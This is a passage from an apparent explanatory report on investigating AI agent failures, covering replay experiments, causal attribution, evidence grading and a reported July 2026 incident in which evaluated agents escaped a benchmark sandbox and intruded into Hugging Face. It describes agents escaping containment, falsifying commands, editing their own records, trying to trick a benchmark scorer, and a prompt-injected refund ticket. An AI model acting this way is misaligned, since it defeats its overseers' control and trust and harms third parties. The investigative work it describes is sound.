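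Deleting a sentence also makes the ticket shorter and might make it read oddly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose two controls that would help. One replaces the injected sentence with a harmless one of the same length, perhaps about the delivery address. If the refund rate stays near 1 in 20, the injected sentence's content mattered rather than its length.

The other is to keep the words and change who they seem to come from. In a study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own reasoning. In the refund case, the investigator could label the ticket more clearly as the customer's words. If that change alone lowered the refund rate, the way the harness builds the context might also be a cause.

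None of these tests clears the refund check, which approved every refund in the replays.

### How often runs recover with nothing changed

Placebo replays matter because agents often recover without help, and how often varies a great deal.

Luan and colleagues restarted their 536 failed runs from the beginning, with no hint about what had gone wrong, and 6.90% succeeded within three attempts. The success rate was 4.29% when they asked the agents to reflect on their failed answer and 3.73% when they added a second model as a critic, so neither method did better than restarting without a hint. Restarting can also make a previously successful run fail. When the team reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

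Some of the recoveries left the original fault in place. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The web pages it loaded didn't contain the data, in the original run or in the rerun. In the rerun, the agent answered 30% from general knowledge of the weather, said that it had done so, and passed because 30% was the expected answer.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed 50 failed runs in each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, starting each replay at an error and leaving that step unchanged. The success rate ranged from 1.0% to 42.1% across the combinations. In the combination with the highest rate, a useless repair would seem to work in about two of every five attempts. Correcting the error there raised the rate only to 49.4%, a gain small enough to be chance.

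An investigator therefore can't use a recovery rate measured on another system. The rate can also differ between steps of a single run, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the intervention.

### Thirteen models propose repairs

Canale and Soulis built this comparison into ReplayRCA. Their agents worked in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails under rules with many exceptions. The benchmark contains 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis chose these runs because the agents failed repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted just before their first irreversible action.

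Each of 13 models read the failed runs and, for each one, proposed one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, executed the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran five placebo replays from the same step with the agent's original action. For step t, original action aₜ and replacement a′, the score is

score = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ

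The diagnosing model couldn't slip the agent a plan, because the researchers removed or shortened the free text in the replacement action.

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't show which model an investigator should use. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points, although choosing the last step does well on some labelled benchmarks.

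Replays from a random step with the agent's original action still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo comparison, a model could have scored 27.7% by choosing a random step and changing nothing. Replays from the first irreversible action succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average, partly because the researchers had selected runs that rarely recovered from that point.

One 44-step run shows how much the placebo can change the conclusion about a repair. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

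| Proposed repair | Successes after the repair | Successes in the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Send a corrected email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Read a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Read a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund amount at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The repair in the last row probably did harm, because the placebo shows that the agent often recovered from step 42 when left alone. Without the placebo, the repair would seem to have had no effect.

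Five replays per step are reasonable for an average over 62 runs but too few for a single incident, where chance could easily turn 2 successes into 4. A single diagnosis isn't very reliable either. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna twice about each failure, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and the two scores for a failure differed by 21 points on average. An investigator who uses a model to propose repairs should ask more than once and test several of the answers.

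### AgenTracer, CausalFlow and REFLECT

Three other methods also change a step and continue the run, but they choose the responsible step differently. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to label failed runs for training a model. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) seeks small repairs that can also serve as training data. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay results to revise an initial diagnosis.

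| Method | Change | Step it names | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | The same model redraws the step | The latest step with an effect | Redrawing is itself the placebo |
| AgenTracer | A model that knows the correct solution writes a better action | The earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed | None described |
| CausalFlow | A model writes three small corrections | Any step where at least one correction makes the run succeed | None described |
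| REFLECT | A repair message goes into the conversation | The suspected step, revised after the replay | Yes, with different sampling settings |

Without a placebo, AgenTracer's published procedure could easily mislead an investigator in the refund case. It starts at the first step, tries one correction at each step, and stops as soon as a run succeeds. If the correction at e2 only reworded the order lookup, the replay would still sample a new plan at e4. Since 7 of the 20 replays from e2 ended without a refund, the procedure would have about a 35% chance of stopping at e2 and identifying the harmless lookup as the cause.

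CausalFlow makes three attempts at each step, and a single success is enough. With three corrections that change nothing important, the chance of blaming e2 would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 0.73

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as randomly as the refund agent. An agent whose later steps are the same on every replay wouldn't have this problem, and the risk is much smaller where CausalFlow reruns a fixed program.

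Bonagiri and colleagues report that they repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). For question-answering tasks, they had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded instead of executing it. The paper's main text lists the maths problems as predicted too, but its appendix lists them as executed. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two question-answering benchmarks confirmed about 91% and 86% of them, so prediction inflated the count somewhat, but most of the counted repairs were real.

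A correction can also add information the agent didn't have. Both AgenTracer and CausalFlow show the correct answer to the model that writes the corrections and tell it not to reveal the answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, CausalFlow's repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark and by 6 on the other, but it didn't fall on maths or programming tasks. Some of the question-answering repairs may therefore have worked by pointing the agent towards the answer rather than by fixing the faulty step.

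*REFLECT* has the best controls of the three. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its tests include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. These controls ran at a temperature of 0.2 and the repairs at 0, so the agent's choices varied more in the controls, and the results aren't fully comparable. *REFLECT* also doesn't explain how the earlier state was restored.

### A step that repairs a run may not have caused the failure

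Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 would repair the run. Their score accepts both fixes, since an operator mainly wants to know what works, but an investigator who has to explain the failure needs to know that the agent never read the policy.

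Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for errors that seemed not to have decided the outcome of a run. It found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Correcting these errors still turned many of the failed runs into successes. In the set-up with the largest gain, the success rate was 1.0% in the placebo replays and 47.2% in the corrected ones, an increase of 46.2 percentage points (95% interval 33.0 to 60.0).

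The judging model may have underestimated how much the errors mattered, or the corrections may have added something new. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while the agents mostly ran on older or smaller models. The set-up with the largest gain also used multiple-choice questions, where one good line of reasoning can be enough to reach the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either way, a successful repair doesn't identify the original cause.

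The same problem arises in the refund case. At e6, the investigator could force the agent to pass the ticket to a manager instead of calling the refund tool. That would probably prevent the refund in nearly every replay, compared with none of the 20 placebo replays, so e6 would score close to 100 points as a repair, more than any other test in this section. But redrawing, which shows where the agent was still undecided, had no effect at e6 because the agent had already made its decision. Forcing an action is still useful for deciding where to put a check, because it shows where somebody could have stopped the refund.

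A test of a component can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the investigator leaves the injected sentence in place and adds a reminder just before e4 that refunds above 50 euros are forbidden. The refund rate might well drop to 1 in 20, but it would be odd to call the missing reminder the cause, because the rule was already in the context. To find a cause, the investigator should remove or correct something the suspected component supplied, since adding help tests a repair instead.

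Luan and colleagues' most successful method has a related limitation. It detected signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating itself or ignoring a constraint, and replayed from the suspicious step with an instruction suited to the problem. One attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for intervening at a random step and 1.31% at the last step. But those comparisons also lacked the tailored instruction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding the right step and how much from the instruction.

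### Evidence from attacks is thin

Shah validated the latest-step rule on artificial models of a run, not on real agents. In the main test, Shah built a three-step run in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. Testing against a known answer is a sensible first check, but the artificial run had none of the complications of a real one, such as a long context or a provider that changes the model. Shah also demonstrates the tool on the support agent that inspired the refund case, but there is no independent answer to check that result against. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah recommends measuring how faithfully a replay matches the recorded run but gives no figure for it.

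The larger studies mostly concern agents that failed at their task without being attacked. Luan and colleagues used web tasks, and Bonagiri and colleagues used maths, programming and research questions. ReplayRCA comes closest to the refund case, because in 33 of its 62 failed runs the customer's ticket contained a false claim that the agent had to ignore, although the claim didn't necessarily cause those failures.

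These studies also mainly test whether a better action would have prevented the failure. Investigators of an attack usually want to know whether the agent would have behaved safely without a particular text, so they have to change the agent's input. The *StateWise* experiments, which compared correct, corrupted and missing memory records, are a better model for this than any of the repair benchmarks.

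A company can test the procedure on its own agent before relying on it. It could take an ordinary ticket that the agent handled correctly, add an instruction to refund in full, and run the agent in a copy of the system with a simulated refund tool. If the agent issues the refund, somebody who doesn't know what was added can redraw each decision and remove each piece of text separately. At 20 replays for each of the refund agent's four decisions and each of five pieces of text, the test would take 180 replays. If the procedure doesn't identify the planted instruction as the cause, the company has no good reason to trust it on a real incident.

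## Dividing the cause among several components

Every replay so far has left the refund check's limit at 500 euros. The investigator now corrects it to 50 euros, leaves the injected sentence in the ticket, and replays the run 20 times from e4. Suppose none of these replays ends in refunds of more than 50 euros. Let T stand for the injected text and G for the faulty check. Removing T lowers the refund rate from 0.70 to 0.05, and correcting G lowers it to 0. The two effects, 0.65 and 0.70, add up to 1.35, nearly twice the refund rate the investigator set out to explain.

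### Why testing one component at a time misleads

The effects add up to more than the total because the refund nearly always needs both faults. Removing either one stops almost every refund, so each component's measured effect is almost as large as the total.

The opposite error occurs when either of two faults would be enough to cause the unsafe action. Suppose the company runs two refund agents, and each would pay the customer if the other didn't. Removing either agent alone has zero effect, because the other pays instead. An investigator who relied on these two tests would conclude that neither agent mattered.

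Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, tested both situations in a simulated payment system. Programs with fixed rules decide whether to ship an order, using messages that can arrive late, twice or not at all. The same inputs always give the same result, so a single replay with one message repaired shows exactly what that fault cost. Sharma planted faults in 365 episodes and then repaired one message at a time:

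| Planted faults | Episodes | Share in which the method named a true cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 169 | 100% |
| Two, both needed for the loss | 126 | 100% |
| Two, either enough for the loss | 70 | 0% |

The method did well on the middle group because repairing either fault fixed the episode, so naming one was enough. In 27.8% of a separate set of 320 episodes, the individual effects did not add up to the total effect of the faults. In 5.6%, every individual effect was zero although the faults together had changed the outcome. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, and Sharma tested no language models.

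Joint causes can be much more common than this. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) planted faults in a pipeline where several language models proposed answers to maths problems and another, the aggregator, combined them. In 138 of 145 bad outcomes, the causes included both a model that made the error and the aggregator, which should have kept it out. The share is high partly because the aggregator had an explicit duty, and the labels count a neglected duty as a cause if fulfilling it would have prevented the outcome. The refund check would count as a cause for the same reason.

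### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among its contributors. The investigator starts with a harmless version of every component, puts the recorded versions back one at a time, and notes how much each one raises the refund rate. A component's share is its average increase over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

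Here n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every set S of components that doesn't contain component i. The value v(S) is the refund rate when the components in S are as recorded and the others are in their harmless versions. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the refund case, the rate is 0 with neither fault, 0 with T alone, 0.05 with G alone and 0.70 with both. Two components can go back in two orders:

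| Order | Increase from T | Increase from G |
|---|---|---|
| T, then G | 0 | 0.70 |
| G, then T | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.375 |

The shares now sum to 0.70, as they should. The check's share is larger only because G alone led to one refund in 20 replays and T alone led to none. A difference of one refund is far too little evidence to conclude that the check contributed more than the ticket.

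A share can also be negative. One of Sharma's programs shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and a lost message sometimes stopped it from shipping an order it should have held. On balance, the faults reduced that program's losses.

Shah applies the same formula to steps instead of components. Each of the model's steps either keeps its recorded action or gets a new one from the same model. Shah tested the program on an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to divide was 0.91, so each of those two steps should have received 0.455. The program gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave the other step roughly zero, for a total of 0.909. The single-step method's effects on the same run added up to more than 0.91. Neither this test nor Shah's test of the latest-step rule involved a real agent.

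### The cost of testing combinations

With n components, there are 2ⁿ combinations to test. T and G have four, and the investigator has already run all but the one with neither fault. Testing all five candidates from the refund case would take 32 combinations, or 640 replays at 20 per combination. Ten components would take 20,480 replays.

Shah's program therefore samples orders at random, pairs each one with its reverse, and stops when it reaches a set budget. It replays a combination every time that combination comes up, because reusing the earlier result would make the shares look more certain than they are. It also follows every order to the end, since stopping early could skip a late step that decided the outcome. With a small budget, the shares have wide margins of error.

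A company that only wants to know what to repair can search for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair would remove the loss. Sharma's search took an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for Shapley values. Repairing the sets it found removed all of the loss caused by faults, while repairing only the fault with the largest individual effect removed 82.4%.

In the refund case, though, this search would stop at the check, because correcting the limit alone prevents every large refund. The company would fix the check without learning that customers can give its agent instructions.

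### Actual causation

The Shapley value measures how much each component contributed. A different approach is to determine whether a particular event was a cause at all, even if a backup would have produced the same outcome.

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B wouldn't have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a standard example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though most people would say that it broke the bottle.

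Halpern's solution is to hold some other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. In full, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other events, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and every event in W had stayed as it actually was.
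3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

An earlier version of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, also allowed the investigator to change the other events, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. Under the modified version, the investigator can only hold those events fixed as they really happened.

Suppose refund agent A pays the 480 euros, and agent B later looks for unpaid refunds and finds none. If the investigator removes A and lets B run freely, B pays, so A fails the but-for test. If the investigator instead keeps B's recorded inaction fixed, removing A prevents the refund, so A was a cause. B was not a cause because it paid nothing.

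The result is less intuitive when both redundant acts happened. Suppose two managers approved the refund and either approval was enough. If one approval were removed and the other held fixed, the refund would still go through. Only removing both would stop it, so the cause is the pair of approvals, and Halpern calls each approval part of a cause.

### Searching for a cause by replay

Halpern's definition assumes that the investigator has equations describing how each event depends on the others. Nobody has such equations for a language model, so in HANSARD Sardianos and colleagues propose using replay instead. The investigator pins the events in W at their recorded values, suppresses X, and measures

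v_W(X) = P_W(harm) − P_W(harm | X suppressed)

where P_W is the share of replays that end in harm with W pinned. X counts as a cause if the lower end of the 95% interval for this difference exceeds a threshold that the investigator reports with the finding.

They also report the compensation-set size, which is the number of agents the investigator had to pin as inactive. It is 0 for T and G, because removing either one lowers the refund rate with no other agents pinned. It is 1 for agent A, which had one backup. A large size means that many other agents could have done the same thing.

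Du and Chen turn these counts into a grade, 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number held fixed. Agent A and each manager's approval would get 1/2. If T and G were both strictly necessary, each would get 1, because the grades don't have to sum to 1. Sardianos and colleagues don't convert their count into a degree of responsibility, because the usual formula counts events that the investigator changed, and under the modified definition the investigator changes none.

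A search can examine only a limited number of sets. With 40 other events, there are 821 sets of at most two to pin. At 20 replays per set, testing a single suspect would take 16,420 replays. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require the report to state the largest size searched. If that size was two, the search would miss an agent with three backups, because it never pinned all three at once.

The search can also miss a cause if its effect is too small to detect with the number of replays run, or if the cause consists of several events and the investigator suppressed only one at a time, as with the two approvals. A failed search therefore doesn't rule out any component, and the investigator can report only that they found no cause within the stated limit.

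A positive result may also be unreliable. With hundreds of sets and a threshold close to zero, some sets will probably show an effect by chance. Pinning can also create situations that couldn't occur, such as agent B reporting nothing to pay while the refund was still open. Sardianos and colleagues see the question of when a replay is valid as the largest gap in their design.

### Acts spread over redundant agents

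Someone who expects an investigation can exploit the weakness of one-at-a-time tests. If five agents can each make a forbidden payment and will do so whenever the others haven't, removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. They propose detecting it with an index called the synergy residual:

ρ = [ v(all) − Σ v(a) ] / v(all)

Here v(all) is the reduction in harm from suppressing all the agents, and v(a) is the reduction from suppressing only agent a. The index is near 1 if suppressing the agents reduces harm only when they are suppressed together, and 0 or below if suppressing individual agents could have prevented the harm.

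Sardianos and colleagues define the index for agents, but the same calculation works for components. For T and G, it gives

ρ = (0.70 − 0.65 − 0.70) / 0.70 ≈ −0.93

because either repair would have prevented most of the harm. For two interchangeable agents that would always pay between them, it gives (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing each one | Shapley shares | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
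| Injected text and faulty check | 0.65 and 0.70 | 0.325 and 0.375 | −0.93 |
| Two interchangeable agents | 0 each | 0.5 each | 1 |
| Ten interchangeable agents | 0 each | 0.1 each | 1 |

Adding more agents reduces each agent's Shapley share but leaves the index at 1. Someone could therefore add agents until every share looks trivial, but the index would still show that the group caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

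However, the index can miss redundancy between two agents when a third is also needed to cause the harm. Suppose a planning agent has to approve the payment before either of two interchangeable agents can make it. Removing the planner prevents all the harm, removing either payer alone prevents none, and removing all three agents prevents all of it. The index is then (1 − 1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 0, the same as for one agent acting alone. Calculating it for only the two payers would give 1. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the index behaves in mixed arrangements like this.

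A high value isn't evidence of a plot either. Companies often run several identical agents so that the service continues if one fails, and the index can't distinguish this from laundering. Individual responsibility can also disappear without any planning by the group. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses factories that each choose which lake to pollute, and finds that individual responsibility is probably hardest to enforce when they choose simultaneously, without knowing what the others will do.

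### What replaces a removed component

Every number in this section depends on what the investigator puts in place of a removed component. Here, the investigator replaced the check's wrong limit with one of 50 euros. If the investigator had instead disabled the check and let the harness continue without a verdict, the refund rate would have stayed at 0.70 with the injected sentence and 0.05 without it. T would then get a share of 0.65, G would get 0, and the wrong limit would seem to have made no difference.

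Both calculations are correct. Disabling the check tests whether the faulty check did more harm than no check, while correcting the limit tests whether a check that followed company policy would have prevented the refund. Someone investigating a policy violation usually wants to know the second.

The same choice arises for the model. If it had planned a full refund every time it read the injected sentence, redrawing e4 would have shown no effect, but replacing the model with one that ignored such instructions could have prevented every refund. The report should therefore name the replacement next to each share.

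### Which components to list, and how finely to divide them

The Shapley value divides the whole effect among the components on the investigator's list, so a component missing from the list gets no share, and its part may be assigned to something else. Sharma demonstrated this with a method that could change only an agent's decisions. In all 365 episodes with planted message faults, the method attributed the entire loss to the agent, for a total of $114,383.40. Sharma points out that this was inevitable because the method could not attribute losses to messages.

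In one episode, a message confirming payment for a $24.99 purchase went missing and another message arrived out of order. The merchant lost $28. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigned $14 to each. The agent-only method assigned the full $28 to the agent for not shipping the goods immediately, even though it had no evidence that the customer had paid.

Sharma presents this as a limitation of the variables in methods such as Shah's. Shah's tool lets an investigator replace a tool's result by hand, but its attribution methods redraw only the model's decisions. On the refund run, they could attribute the unsafe action to the plan at e4 but not to the 500-euro limit.

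Splitting a component can also change the shares. Suppose the injected text consists of two sentences, "ignore your rules" and "refund in full", and has no effect unless both are present. If the investigator treats them as separate components, the shares become:

| List of components | Ticket's total share | Check's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole injected text, check | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| First sentence, second sentence, check | 0.433 | 0.267 |

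The ticket now seems to have contributed more than the check, although nothing about the incident has changed. A company that wanted to play down its wrong limit could choose the longer list. Du and Chen's grade avoids this problem for messages from the same author, because it stays the same however the author divides them.

Grouping components too broadly also causes errors. Sharma first grouped the message faults by type, such as delays and swaps. Combining the separately generated groups failed to reproduce the original run in 199 of 240 episodes because the types interact, with some messages able to swap places only after a delay had brought them closer together. Listing each difference from a fault-free run instead reproduced all 240 episodes.

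For the refund, a sensible list of components would have one entry for each thing that somebody could repair separately. The investigator should choose this list before seeing any results. If another reasonable list reverses the ranking, the investigator should say so in the report.

### Causal shares and blame

The check's share of 0.375 is about 54% of the total, but this doesn't mean the employee who set the limit is 54% to blame. The Shapley formula leaves out what the employee foresaw, intended and was free to do. People consider all three when they assign blame, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

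Responsibility also depends on what each component was assigned to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a verifier shouldn't be held responsible for missing an error it wasn't assigned to check for, just because it could have caught it. The refund tool could have refused the 480 euros if it had had its own limit, but that alone doesn't put it at fault. Du and Chen found that changing only the standard of duty, while keeping the causal facts the same, reversed findings of fault in 69.8% of cases.

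An attacker can make an innocent person's work a real cause of the unsafe action. For example, the injected sentence could be an instruction to refund in full only if the account contains a note from a particular employee. Deleting the harmless note would then prevent the full refund, so the note would pass the but-for test. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent person became a full cause in every one. Their method never assigned fault to that person, because it also requires evidence that the accused broke a duty.

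Formal measures don't reliably match people's judgements of responsibility either. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants by Saxena and colleagues, *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), in which no formal measure consistently matched those judgements. One mismatch, which *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out, is that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributed more to the task. Another arises in large groups, where a measure described in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gives each person who overuses a shared resource only a low degree of blame. The paper suggests that the law also weighs other considerations when it imposes penalties.

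## What the findings may claim

The investigator now has a paid refund, two suspected causes and replay results for both. A report can overstate this evidence even if every test was sound. Claiming that the injected sentence caused the refund requires stronger evidence than claiming that the agent paid 480 euros, and claiming that the company is answerable requires stronger evidence still.

### Grading the evidence

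Sardianos and colleagues propose HANSARD, an architecture that sorts findings into four tiers and limits what a report may say at each tier. They use "principal" to mean the person or organisation an agent acts for.

| Tier | Evidence | What the report may contain | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story drawn from the trace | A hypothesis to test | The ticket probably misled the model |
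| E1 | A sealed trace from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps | A description of what the recorder captured, and advice on repairs | The check approved 480 euros at e5 |
| E2 | E1 plus replay tests, with intervals and the limits of the search | A claim about causes | Without the injected sentence, the refund rate fell from 70% to 5% |
| E3 | E2 plus matching records from independent recorders in other organisations | A claim that names a principal | The agent that paid the refund was acting for this company |

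The tier a finding can reach depends on how the company prepared before the incident. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. Sealed recording and the details needed for replay make E1 and E2 possible, and E3 also requires standing agreements with other organisations to keep matching records. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real investigations to end at E1 because that evidence is easy to obtain. They warn that using it to accuse a named party leads investigators to confident but wrong conclusions.

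HANSARD also has three separate outputs. The first lists causes, and the second uses Shapley values to divide the effect among the agents. The third, accountability, follows the records of who acted on whose behalf, from the agents back to people and organisations, and assesses what each could have foreseen and controlled. For the refund, it would cover whether anyone reviewed the limit after the employee typed 500, which no replay can show. Sardianos and colleagues would give a court the evidence and the measures but no verdict.

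### Fixing the claim before reading the records

The tiers grade evidence, but a vague claim can't be graded at all. "Our agent follows the refund policy" doesn't specify which version of the policy, which refunds or which month. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when four things are settled before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
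- the records needed, who writes them, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

A usable claim for the refund company would be: "From 1 to 30 September, the agent paid no refund above 50 euros, as version 3 of the refund policy requires." The supporting records would be the payment provider's statement and the harness's log.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if the records include every action in scope and every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

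The paper works through a constructed case about a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment beforehand, through an authorization server (a separate program that issues permissions). Three emails from March show how the verdicts work:

- For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server holds no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim for the whole month.
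- For another, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The permission may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate finding.
- The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains three, and the signature is valid. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. This is undecidable too.

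### Why a sealed log can't show that nothing happened

The central argument of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* compares two possible histories that leave the same records. Applied to the refund agent, it goes like this:

1. In history A, the agent paid two refunds in September, of 20 and 35 euros, and the harness logged both. The claim that it paid none above 50 euros is true.
2. In history B, the agent also paid 480 euros, and the harness left that payment out of the log. The claim is false.
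3. The log has the same two entries in both histories. So do the hash chain, the signatures and any copy of the latest digest that an outside service holds, because the missing payment never entered any of them.
4. An investigator who reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in B, and "contradicted" would be wrong in A, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

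In symbols, let R(A) and R(B) be the records that each history leaves, and let d be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Then

R(A) = R(B) ⟹ d(R(A)) = d(R(B))

The same reasoning applies to any log. No sound rule can return "supported" if an extra violation could have happened without changing any record outside the audited party's control.

Showing a violation is much easier. If the payment provider's statement contains a 480-euro refund by the agent, that one entry contradicts the claim, because every history that could have produced the statement includes the refund.

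The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers are accurate. The assumption that the party never invents actions is too strong, since Dai and colleagues made a real harness log events that never happened. Without it, the sealed log is still insufficient, because more histories then fit the same records. But dropping it weakens the other half of the argument, because a violation that appears only in the harness's log could be an invention. The investigator should confirm such a violation in another source before calling the claim contradicted.

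The paper answers three objections. The first is that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough, but the proof shows that it isn't. The second is that a person should approve every action individually. The paper's reply is that constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking, and that an auditor can still check a single approval for a defined batch. Preferring batch approval is a reasonable design choice, but it doesn't follow from the proof. The third objection is that the logging that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires is enough. According to the paper, the article requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

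The paper does not test how well auditors perform with this method, because its email case is constructed and no agent ran in it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software in an isolated test environment. The agents got out of that environment and reached Hugging Face over the internet. Several organisations investigated, each with different records:

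| Record | Who held it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the attackers' actions, from a code sandbox they had used | Hugging Face | Covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover |
| Transcripts of agent runs, including the models' written reasoning | OpenAI, which gave METR about 1,300 | Most lack a small part of the run; agents falsified some commands |
| An unauthorised message board where the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI, which gave METR a copy | The agents wrote it and tried to edit or delete messages |
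| Files the agents had stored in an account at another company | OpenAI, which preserved them | Covers only what the agents put there |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse the log, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the total is a poor measure of how much damage the attackers did.

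*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) explains that Hugging Face also corrected its wording about the duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the attackers were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for only about two and a half.

### How investigators linked the agents to the attack

Hugging Face's records showed that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The link came from comparing two companies' evidence. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the following sequence:

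1. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at the other company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack.
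4. Hugging Face also reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account appeared in its investigation.

Any one of these matches could have another explanation, but together they are strong evidence because the two organisations collected their records separately before comparing them. E3 requires this kind of agreement. But without sealed recording set up beforehand, HANSARD would keep the finding at E0, the same tier as a guess from reading a trace. That seems too strict. A seal would have made later changes easier to detect, but even without one, the two companies' records are unlikely to match by coincidence.

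The match identified OpenAI's systems but couldn't show how many agents took part or which models they ran on. The timeline Schneier quotes refers to "the agent". METR had access to OpenAI's transcripts, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR can't rule out that other models contributed a little.

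### What the evidence says about motive

Hugging Face inferred from the recovered actions that the agent was trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that the agent wasn't trying to break anything, because it made every destructive call to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. The simulated calls are good evidence that the agent avoided some kinds of damage, but much weaker evidence of its purpose.

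METR could read what the agents wrote while choosing their actions. It concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that agents could trick it into passing them. Platformer reported this as a correction to its earlier account.

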